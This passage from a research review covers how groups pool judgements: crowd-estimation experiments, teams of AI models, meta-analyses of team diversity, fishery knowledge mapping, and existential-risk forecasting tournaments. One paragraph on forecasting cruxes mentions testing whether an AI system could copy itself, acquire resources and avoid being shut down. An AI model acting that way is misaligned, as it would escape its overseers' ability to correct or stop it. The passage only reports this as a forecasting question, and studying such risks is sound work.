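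After discussion, members of the same group gave more similar answers, as Lorenz's students had, but the groups' answers differed more from one another. The group answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, so discussion can sometimes reduce a shared error, which adding more people cannot do. Averaging the answers from several discussions then cancels some of the errors that arose within individual groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first answers.

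The comparison between group and individual answers used only the 280 groups in which all five members gave valid answers, or 1,400 of the 5,180 participants. These people may have been more careful than the rest, although the laboratory result makes it unlikely that this fully explains the finding. The larger limitation is the type of question. People can estimate the height of a tower by counting floors, and they can recognise a good argument about it, but arguments about a danger that has never occurred are harder to check.

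### How the results fit together

Lorenz's students received only numbers, which they could move towards or ignore. Navajas's crowd exchanged reasons, so someone who had misunderstood a question or made a tenfold error could find out. Both kinds of communication made answers within a group more alike. But Navajas and colleagues kept their groups separate, so the crowd as a whole stayed diverse, while each of Lorenz's groups was a single pool of 12.

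Becker's networks fall between these cases. Their members also exchanged only numbers, but the average improved because people with worse guesses revised them more. Nobody had a privileged position in Lorenz's groups either, since all the students could see each other's estimates or their average, yet the average improved only slightly. Differences in the questions and in how researchers average the answers probably explain some of this. Lorenz also had only four groups per question in each condition, so a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected.

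The experiments favour a procedure in which members write down their own estimates before anyone speaks. They then discuss their reasons in several small groups that have no contact with one another, and revise their estimates in private. The organiser combines the revised estimates with a median or another average that is robust to extreme guesses. The IDEA protocol in the Odyssean Process follows nearly the same order but uses one panel, whereas Navajas and colleagues used many separate groups. As with any panel that shares its evidence, separate groups offer less protection against error if they all start from the same faulty report.

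### Committed minorities

Influence can also change what a group does without making it more accurate. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment on committed minorities that Centola and three colleagues published in 2018. Online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people played a naming game. In each round, two players saw a photograph of a face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. Within a few rounds, the whole group settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. The old name survived when confederates made up less than about 25 percent of the group, but at 25 percent or more, the rest of the group usually switched to the new one.

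The experiment measured a change of convention. A face in a photograph has no correct name, and players switched names because they earned money by matching their partners. The 25 percent figure varies with how much people earn by matching and how many past rounds they take into account. The result may help explain how a new habit such as wearing masks catches on, but it gives no reason to believe a determined minority about the size of a danger.

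### Groups that include AI systems

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with large language models, AI systems that work with text. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let teams of four models discuss questions from five standard tests before voting. The teams scored lower than their best single model on all five tests, by 0.5 to 10.5 percentage points. Teams told which member was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four of the five, but still scored lower than they would have by adopting a correct answer whenever a member had one. In survival-ranking exercises with older, smaller models, teams did worse than the one member that had the expert information, even when that member was identified, and the gap widened as teams grew from two members to eight. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and the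 others'. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers to questions about science and technology. Among the 507 people who took part, the accuracy of individual judges rose from 41 percent before a debate to 58 percent after it, and the accuracy of majority votes rose from 43 to 63 percent. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing, and discussing it with two AI models added little. Weaker AI models improved less consistently when they judged debates. Enlarging their panels from three models to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, and discussion helped only when the panels of seven included different models.

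### Small stakes

None of these experiments varied the stakes, and a mistake cost the participants a few dollars at most. The arithmetic of averaging is the same whatever the stakes, but whether people share facts that few others know depends on their motives. Governments and officials often hide what they know, while the players choosing a job candidate had no reason to. High stakes could also make people listen more carefully or stay until the end of the meeting, which would help the larger groups most.

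| Study | Group sizes | Task | Best size | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuqua School of Business | One person up to a whole class | Valuing a bottle full of nickels | Larger is better, but most of the gain comes early | Classroom exercise |
| Saha Roy and colleagues | 1 to 17, without contact | Spotting objects in photographs | Fewer than 17 are enough | Laboratory test |
| Tausczik and Huang | 4, 8, 16 and 32 | Hidden profile of job candidates | 8, on thin evidence | Bonus of up to $1 |
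| Hashmi and colleagues | 5 to 40 | Battery of varied online tasks | 25 to 35 | Test score |
| Straub and colleagues | 1 and 2 | Classifying wildlife photographs | 1, or 2 if an untrained person has a trained partner | Errors in wildlife records |
| Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021 | 1 and 3 | Assigning students to rooms | 3 for complex problems | Online game |
| Lorenz and colleagues | 12 | Estimating facts about Switzerland | Not tested | Up to 1.40 francs per estimate |
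| Becker and Brackbill | 40 | Estimating quantities such as calories | Not tested | Online quiz |
| Navajas and colleagues | Groups of 5 within a crowd | Estimating general-knowledge quantities | Four or more groups of 5 | Quiz at a public event |
| Centola and colleagues, 2018 | About 20 to 30 | Agreeing on a name for a face | None, since no answer is correct | Small payments for matching |
| Pappu and colleagues | 2, 4 and 8 AI models | Ranking items for survival | 2, judged against the expert member | None |
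| Carro and colleagues | 2 to 4 people, or 3 and 7 AI models | Judging debates about science | No clear difference between 3 and 7 models | Online study |

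## Field studies and meta-analyses of diverse teams

Experiments with quizzes and puzzles last an hour or two, whereas a product team or a board of directors may work together for years. Researchers have measured how much members of such teams differ in age, training, values and other attributes, and compared this with how well the teams perform. Individual studies often conflict. Greater ethnic diversity was associated with better performance by US federal agencies in one study and worse performance in another.

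A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. This keeps a reviewer from citing only the studies that support her view. But the average will still be too high if researchers publish their results mainly when diversity seems to help, or if the reviewer decides which studies to include after seeing what they found. In a registered report, a journal examines the question and methods before anyone collects the data and agrees to publish whatever the outcome, which guards against the reviewer's bias.

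Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They searched in 13 languages, asked 579 authors for further results, and gathered 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. Many came from dissertations or from papers that mentioned diversity only as a background variable, whose authors have less reason to report selectively. The teams typically had 3 to 25 members, and almost half were management teams. The performance measures included company profits, sports results and supervisors' ratings.

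### The size of the effect

On average, more diverse teams performed very slightly better.

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range covering 80% of correlations | Variance explained by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Sex and age | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | −0.178 to 0.205 | 0.02% |
| Cognitive | Level and subject of education | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.171 to 0.212 | 0.04% |
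| Job-related | Length of service and job function | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.150 to 0.233 | 0.18% |
| All kinds | | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 | −0.167 to 0.215 | 0.06% |

The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, while the 80 percent range shows how much the underlying correlations vary after allowing for chance.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that is associated with diversity, so a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 1 percent. Wallrich and colleagues chose 0.1 in advance as the smallest correlation that would matter in practice, and all three averages were significantly below it. If scores follow a bell curve, the more diverse of two teams performs better about 53 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.1, and 51 percent of the time at 0.024.

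Wallrich and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a matter of judgement. A government might welcome even a tiny improvement in a panel whose mistakes could kill millions of people, if the change was cheap. But most of the data are correlations from existing teams, so they do not show that making a panel more diverse would improve it.

The average for demographic diversity is especially fragile, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers removed 23 papers with apparent reporting errors. Significant negative results for demographic diversity also appeared in print only about a third as often as expected, though the true figure could be anywhere from 13 to 73 percent. Papers that set out to test the effect of diversity reported stronger links than papers that mentioned it in passing. Someone who reads only the headline claims will therefore probably overestimate the effect.

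### Tasks, settings and ratings

Because the correlations vary so much, Wallrich and colleagues looked for moderators, features of a team, task or study that strengthen or weaken the link between diversity and performance. The average correlation was 0.056 for creativity and innovation and 0.020 for other outcomes. It was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. Cognitive and job-related diversity were also more positively related to performance when tasks were complex. These differences fit the idea that variety helps people search for solutions, but even the higher correlations explain only about 0.3 percent of the variance in performance.

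The link did not vary significantly with how much members depended on one another or with the decade in which researchers collected the data. It was more positive in countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy, perhaps because members there feel freer to contradict their leader. The researchers could not test the effect of members feeling safe to speak up, or of the team valuing diversity, because too few studies had recorded either.

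Wallrich and colleagues conclude that "context matters", but none of the moderators they registered in advance explained as much as 5 percent of the differences between correlations. About 92 percent of the variance was between correlations from the same sample of teams, for example between two kinds of diversity or two measures of performance, and less than 2 percent was between samples. A team's country and industry are the same for every correlation from its sample, so they can explain much of the variation only if one setting helps some kinds of diversity and hurts others.

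Some of the differences between kinds of diversity may come from what raters already believe about mixed teams. Ratings by members, leaders or outsiders made job-related diversity look better, and demographic diversity look worse, than objective measures did. On objective measures alone, the average was 0.025 for both, close to the 0.020 for cognitive diversity.

### Measures that miss cognitive diversity

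Differences between members can make a group much more accurate in the models but hardly matter in the field data. The NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (2021) describes the evidence as disappointing and reports that researchers have struggled to show that diverse groups reliably find better solutions. The gap between the models and the data still needs an explanation, but it is narrower than it looks, because the models predict a benefit only under certain conditions, and the random teams in the simulation behind the Hong-Page theorem won by only about 2 percent.

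Field studies may be measuring the wrong differences. The models concern differences in how people solve problems, but about 60 percent of the "cognitive" correlations that Wallrich and colleagues found concerned the level or subject of people's education, which is only a rough guide to how someone thinks.

The formulas used to measure diversity also cause problems. Many studies measure age diversity by the standard deviation. A team aged 30, 30, 60 and 60 has a standard deviation of 15 years, while one aged 30, 40, 50 and 60 has a standard deviation of about 11. The first team counts as more diverse, even though it has only two ages and could easily split into two camps. On the most common index for categories, a marketer differs as much from a salesperson as from an engineer.

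A simple calculation can estimate how poor the measures would have to be to hide a large effect. Suppose that education is related to performance only through its link with true cognitive diversity. The observed correlation is then the correlation between education and cognitive diversity multiplied by the correlation between cognitive diversity and performance. If the first is 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.020 implies a true effect of only 0.067. For the true effect to be 0.3, the correlation between education and cognitive diversity would have to be about 0.07. That is possible for a measure as crude as level of education, but it would mean that these studies had barely measured cognitive diversity.

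*Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* (Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray, 2021) measured cognitive diversity more directly. The researchers asked 33 people involved with the cod fishery in the western Baltic to draw diagrams of what affects the fish, and calculated how much each pair of diagrams differed. Diagrams by people with different roles, such as a fisher and a manager, differed more than diagrams by people with the same role. Occupation may therefore be a reasonable guide to cognitive diversity when it determines what people see of the problem. The study did not test whether mixed groups understood the fishery better.

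### Conflict that offsets better information

Diverse teams may have more information but also more friction, and these effects may cancel out. Triana, Kim and colleagues (2021) examined this in *The Relationship Between Team Deep‐Level Diversity and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis of 94 papers covering 24,425 teams. Deep-level diversity, meaning differences in personality, values and culture, had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, according to the summary by Wallrich and colleagues. Its correlation was 0.14 with conflict and −0.13 with good teamwork.

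These figures support the idea of friction but make a large hidden benefit unlikely. If conflict had a correlation of −0.3 with performance, diversity's effect through conflict would be 0.14 × −0.3, or about −0.04. A benefit of about 0.03 would bring the total back to −0.01. Other kinds of friction could add to the damage, but the links are all weak.

Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested the cancelling explanation more directly in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, which draws on 218 studies of differences in sex, age, ethnicity, education, job function and experience. If the explanation were right, diversity should predict both a tendency to split into camps and a fuller exchange of information. It predicted neither well, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.06. The only significant path from diversity in their full model showed that ethnically diverse teams exchanged slightly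 less information. Teams that split into camps tended to have much poorer exchange of information and lower objective performance, but these kinds of diversity barely predicted such splits.

The two meta-analyses are compatible, because differences in values may cause quarrels that differences in age or training do not. Reineke and colleagues had few studies of some links, including only seven on ethnicity and information, and often had to use team cohesion as a proxy for the absence of camps. Still, for the attributes that organisations most often record, cancelling seems to be a minor part of the explanation.

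### How people come to be in a team

Teams in organisations do not form at random. A hospital may assign its most diverse team to its hardest cases, which would make diversity look less useful than it is. Selection can also exaggerate the benefit. Wallrich and colleagues suggest that the small positive result for sex diversity may arise because firms that recruit women draw on talent that other firms overlook. Performance may also increase diversity, if successful firms find it easier to attract people from many backgrounds.

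Experiments avoid these problems if researchers assign people to teams at random. Wallrich and colleagues found few experiments that met their criteria, most of them in artificial settings, and the results did not differ significantly from those of the other studies. They also cite a field experiment in which student teams started real companies. Teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better, whatever their average ability. Selection may therefore hide a benefit of diversity in some organisations, but there is too little evidence to say that it generally does.

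### Models that do not describe real teams

The models also assume conditions that working teams lack. Averaging guesses does not require members to understand one another, and in the search models everyone recognises an improvement and nobody loses time explaining it. Performance in the models is the accuracy of the group's answer, while many field studies measure top managers' performance by their company's finances, which also depend on competitors, interest rates and luck. The average correlation for financial results was 0.011, compared with 0.033 for other outcomes.

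Diverse teams also do not necessarily have varied discussions. According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many methods that help groups solve problems work by keeping several solutions under consideration while the group moves towards agreement. This can happen when members are slow to change their minds or when each communicates with only a few others. Six people with similar backgrounds might keep four plans under discussion for a month, while six very different people might adopt the chairman's plan on the first day. A measure based on members' attributes would rate the second group as more diverse, even though its discussion was less varied.

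The relationship between diversity and team performance may also be curved. If some diversity helps and a lot hurts, the average correlation could be near zero even though diversity matters. Of the 534 English-language reports in Wallrich and colleagues' data, 33 tested for a curve, and only one of these properly tested whether the benefit reversed at high levels of diversity.

The NOMIS Foundation article suggests that diversity matters more for choosing and describing problems than for solving a problem that someone else has defined. If so, diversity would be most useful for noticing neglected dangers. This is plausible, but studies that score teams on an assigned task cannot test it.

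Poor measures and unrealistic models seem the most likely explanation for the gap. The field data therefore do not refute the claim that differences in thinking can help, but they are strong evidence against expecting a panel to judge better because its members differ in age, sex or schooling.

### Pooling what people know about a fishery

Some fisheries research avoids several of these problems because it records what people think and combines their views by a fixed rule. It also provides the field evidence closest to governing a shared hazard, since many people affect a fish stock, no one sees the whole system, and scientific data are often limited. In *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021), people who fish for striped bass in Massachusetts or manage the fishery described how the fishery works.

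The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (Aminpour Mohammadabadi, 2020), describes the procedure used in an earlier version of the study. Thirteen recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 managers each drew a map online, with arrows from causes to effects. Each arrow had a strength between −1 and 1, so a strong harmful effect of commercial fishing on the bass might be −0.8. The researchers averaged the maps within each group and then took the median of the three group maps. If the groups rated the effect at −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2, the combined map would show −0.5.

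Recreational fishers emphasised social influences on the fish, commercial fishers biological ones, and managers regulation. Scientists ranked the maps of diverse groups above those of uniform ones, without knowing which group had produced which map. Network analysis also showed that a diverse group captured more of the system's feedbacks, such as fewer fish leading to tighter rules, which let the fish recover. Aminpour and colleagues then generated virtual groups at random from the patterns in the real maps, and diversity again improved the results.

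"Accurate" in this research means close to what scientists believe. The panel relied on its own expertise, and the researchers scored the virtual groups against an existing model for managing the fishery. Nobody checked whether the maps predicted bass numbers in later years. A group that shared a mistake with the scientists would score well, and fishers who had noticed something the scientists had missed could score lower for it. Group size may also have affected the results, since the combined map in the thesis drew on 32 people and the others on 8 to 13.

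An earlier study of pike fishing in Germany, *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (Aminpour, Gray and Jetter), used the same approach with 218 people and compared their maps with those of 17 scientists. The combined map matched about 70 percent of the scientists' strong causal links. The maps of anglers, club managers and fishery managers matched 53 to 63 percent, and a random baseline matched about 30 percent.

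How closely the combined map matched the scientists' views depended heavily on the rule for combining the maps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a plain average of all 218 maps scored 0.36. Averaging within the three groups and then across them scored 0.56, and taking the median across the groups instead scored 0.65. With the plain average, larger samples could do worse than smaller ones. The thesis attributes this to things everyone can see, such as reeds and bait fish, crowding out specialised knowledge. Kao and Couzin's subgroups similarly reduce the influence of a shared cue.

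A simpler possible reason is that some of the apparent benefit of diversity came from listening more to the people with the most training. Anglers made up 62 percent of the sample and fishery managers 14 percent, so treating the groups equally gave the managers much more influence. About 85 percent of the managers had taken a course in fishery management, compared with 7 percent of the anglers. The researchers also picked the median because it agreed best with the scientists on these data, though the striped bass study then used it on new data.

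Taking the median can hide early warnings. If two of the three groups leave out a link, its strength counts as zero for each of them, and the median is zero however strongly the third group believes in the link. This keeps one group's prejudice out of the map, but it would also remove a danger that only commercial fishers had noticed.

Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder diversity matters*, asked 210 anglers and guides to rate the quality of bonefishing in South Florida at intervals from 1975 to 2015. They measured a group's error as its distance from the average of all 210, which a random sample will naturally resemble. The average error was 3.3 percent for random groups of 66 and 17.5 percent for the youngest anglers. Even so, people with 20 years' experience had an error of only 1.4 percent. The result is useful to a manager who wants to survey fewer people, but it does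 not show that the ratings matched the actual quality of the fishing.

The participants in these studies shared their knowledge with researchers, not with a regulator about to set catch limits. A commercial fisher who expected a smaller quota might understate the effect of commercial fishing on the bass. The participants also knew the water well, many from decades of fishing it, whereas people facing an unprecedented danger would lack such experience.

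## Forecasting tournaments and markets on catastrophic risks

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for possible future events, such as a change of government, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. This tests a group's judgement against actual events, which the fishery studies did not do. Tournaments have shown that some people and some methods of combining forecasts predict ordinary political events better than others. But in the largest tournament on human extinction, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after four months of debate, and nobody has a good way to find out which group was right.

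### Brier scores

Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a ceasefire will last until June. Her score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it lasts and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it collapses. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.

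Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the penalty for getting the probability wrong, and it is zero when p equals q. If the ceasefire really has an 80 percent chance, a forecaster who says 100 percent to sound decisive worsens her expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

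### The trouble with scoring rare risks

The expected penalty for misjudging the odds almost disappears when probabilities are very small. Suppose the true chance of a deadly laboratory accident this year is 1 in 1,000. Ana says 1 in 1,000 and Ben says 1 in 100. Ben's mistake could lead a government to spend ten times too much on protection, but it adds only 0.009², or 0.000081, to his expected penalty. If there is no accident, Ana scores 0.000001 and Ben 0.0001. If there is one, Ben gets the better (lower) score, 0.980 against 0.998, even though Ana had the odds right.

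Asking more questions helps to distinguish the two forecasters, but only slowly. A year without an accident is only 1.009 times as likely on Ana's estimate as on Ben's (0.999/0.99). The evidence would favour Ana by 20 to 1 only after about 330 such years, or after 330 independent risks of the same size had all passed without an accident. Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the same difficulty in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If researchers ask about events with a one-in-a-billion chance, probably none will happen, and a forecaster who said 1 percent will score almost the same as one who said one in a million.

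Scoring can also reward forecasters who dismiss rare dangers. If 100 unrelated dangers each have a 1 percent chance of occurring, a forecaster who always says zero has an expected Brier score of 0.01, barely worse than the 0.0099 for one who gives the exact probability. There is more than a one-in-three chance that none of the dangers occurs, which would give the first forecaster a perfect score. A long record of correctly predicting that nothing would happen is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's judgement about the risk of a catastrophe.

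### What the Good Judgment Project established

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, began a four-year tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania entered it with a team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project, and won. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Tetlock and Mellers picked the most accurate 2 percent of their volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams to sharpen one another's thinking. The IARPA official who managed the programme said the project beat the control group by more than 50 percent.

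Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2014 that training in probability, discussion in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. The training taught people, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened. Pooling the forecasts improved accuracy further. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the aggregated forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. The superforecasters' score was still about a quarter lower (better) after averaging had removed much of the individual error.

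The simplest weighted aggregation gives more influence to people with better records. If three forecasters say 60, 70 and 90 percent, and the third counts double, the average is 77.5 percent instead of 73.3. An organiser can also move an average away from 50 percent, which forecasters call extremising. Suppose five analysts start from even odds on a coup, each sees a different and independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70 percent. Their combined evidence justifies nearly 99 percent. If all five have read the same report, 70 percent is still right. For a rare danger, extremising would push a panel's 3 percent closer to zero, which makes sense only if the members have independent reasons to think the danger unlikely.

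Much of the project's advantage over professional intelligence analysts may have come from its method of aggregation rather than its volunteers' skill. A commenter in the online discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the project pooled its volunteers' forecasts with its own algorithm, while the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market with little trading. When both groups used markets, they did about equally well. If aggregation made the difference, similar methods could also improve expert panels.

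The questions also suited the method, because they were written to have indisputable outcomes and most were resolved within a year or two. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* objects that real problems are messier and that superforecasters are a tiny fraction of people who volunteered because they enjoy forecasting. Karger adds that the project did not examine how well forecasters explained their reasoning. US intelligence agencies made little use of such forecasts, partly because officials wanted reasons as well as a number. Analysts also had little incentive to take part, since they risked embarrassment if they were wrong and might get no lasting credit if they were right.

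### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tournaments of this kind depend on quick feedback, which questions about human extinction cannot provide. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore proposed new tournaments that would still score short-term forecasts but also test other ways to advance long-term debates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022.

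The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two figures, which must be a mistake because the organisers' own breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks, 9 in climate and 15 in general long-run risks.

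Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated and revised again. Finally, the teams saw one another's forecasts and could make a last change. The tournament had 59 questions (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). Many covered several dates, which probably explains why the organisers later counted 172.

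The tournament's organisers defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, participants could instead earn money for persuasive arguments, for forecasts of smaller events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that won't be resolved in their lifetime, but if most participants share a mistake, it rewards those who predict the mistake.

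| Median estimate of the risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% | about 1 |

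For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in each field. The two groups agreed on natural causes, for which there are millions of years of data, so the gap was not simply due to experts exaggerating everything. Astral Codex Ten found similar agreement on how much the planet will warm and how often the World Health Organization will declare an emergency. The groups disagreed on unprecedented events, where a forecaster has to decide which past events, if any, are comparable.

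Because of this gap, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI would be worth eight times as much on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters'. Clancy estimated whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers it creates, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger suggests testing a policy with both sets of numbers. If the policy looks sensible with both, the disagreement doesn't matter much; otherwise, a government should admit that it is uncertain. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low.

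### Four months of debate

The AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high, down from 12 times. Karger puts little weight on even this change, which may have been a response to the news, and calls the persuasion "largely a wash". The Forecasting Research Institute also reports, in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

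The debates varied in quality. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert would cite estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In others, one person pointed out a fact that the other had forgotten, and the other revised their forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly, and he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Navajas's groups of five, by contrast, sat together and discussed one question at a time.

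Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). People look for evidence that confirms their views, and they do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. The explanation could apply equally to superforecasters who were too dismissive, since they faced no embarrassing outcome either.

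The make-up of the groups may also have widened the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. But selection could also have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some very worried experts may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks.

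Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that a participant's answers on different dangers partly reflect a single general outlook. A pessimistic outlook may be correct, but a panel that overestimates one danger may overestimate the others too. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because someone can predict other people's answers well without knowing whether those answers are correct.

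### Eleven concerned and eleven skeptical participants

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which involved 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the 11 experts in the "concerned" group. Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters. Participants read background material, talked by video and wrote summaries of each other's arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

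Among concerned participants, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end. Among skeptics, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their revisions. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap.

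The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would have raised the skeptics' estimate of the risk from about 0.1 to 1 percent, but they thought it had only about a 1 percent chance of happening. Even one of the strongest cruxes would on average close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap. In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 such questions.

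Despite their different headline figures, the two sides had similar long-term expectations of AI and disagreed mostly about timing. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance of a severe outcome from AI, such as extinction or a major fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. A government could therefore find support from both sides for AI safety research, though they would disagree about how urgent it is.

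The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments and to the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. The median of such a panel depends mainly on whom the organiser invites. With 12 skeptics and 10 concerned participants, the median would be close to a skeptic's figure, and with the numbers reversed it could be a hundred times higher. The forecasts also don't determine whether to use the arithmetic mean of 0.12 and 20 percent, which is about 10 percent, or the geometric mean, which is about 1.5 percent.

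### The first 38 outcomes

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. The public's scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, and only 3 percent of participants would score lower than that.

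The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median beat about 84 percent of participants. This is clear weak synergy, but around one participant in six would still have beaten it, and, as with Galton's ox, nobody knew beforehand which ones.

Individual forecasters did worse on average than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was probably slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules scored well, even though they take no account of danger, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. These results do not justify replacing panels with trend lines, because a trend line cannot be used to predict the first use of a new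 weapon. But where a trend exists, a panel should have to explain any departure from it.

Superforecasters and experts also shared some large errors. Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. Across three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Because the errors ran in both directions, assuming that participants always expect too little change would not correct the forecasts.

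A later panel made a similar mistake about AI. In 2025 the institute published forecasts by 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most thought AI would not reach that level before 2030, but tests showed that one model already had. A panel can thus give useful advice about how much an event would raise the risk, even when it is wrong about when the event will happen.

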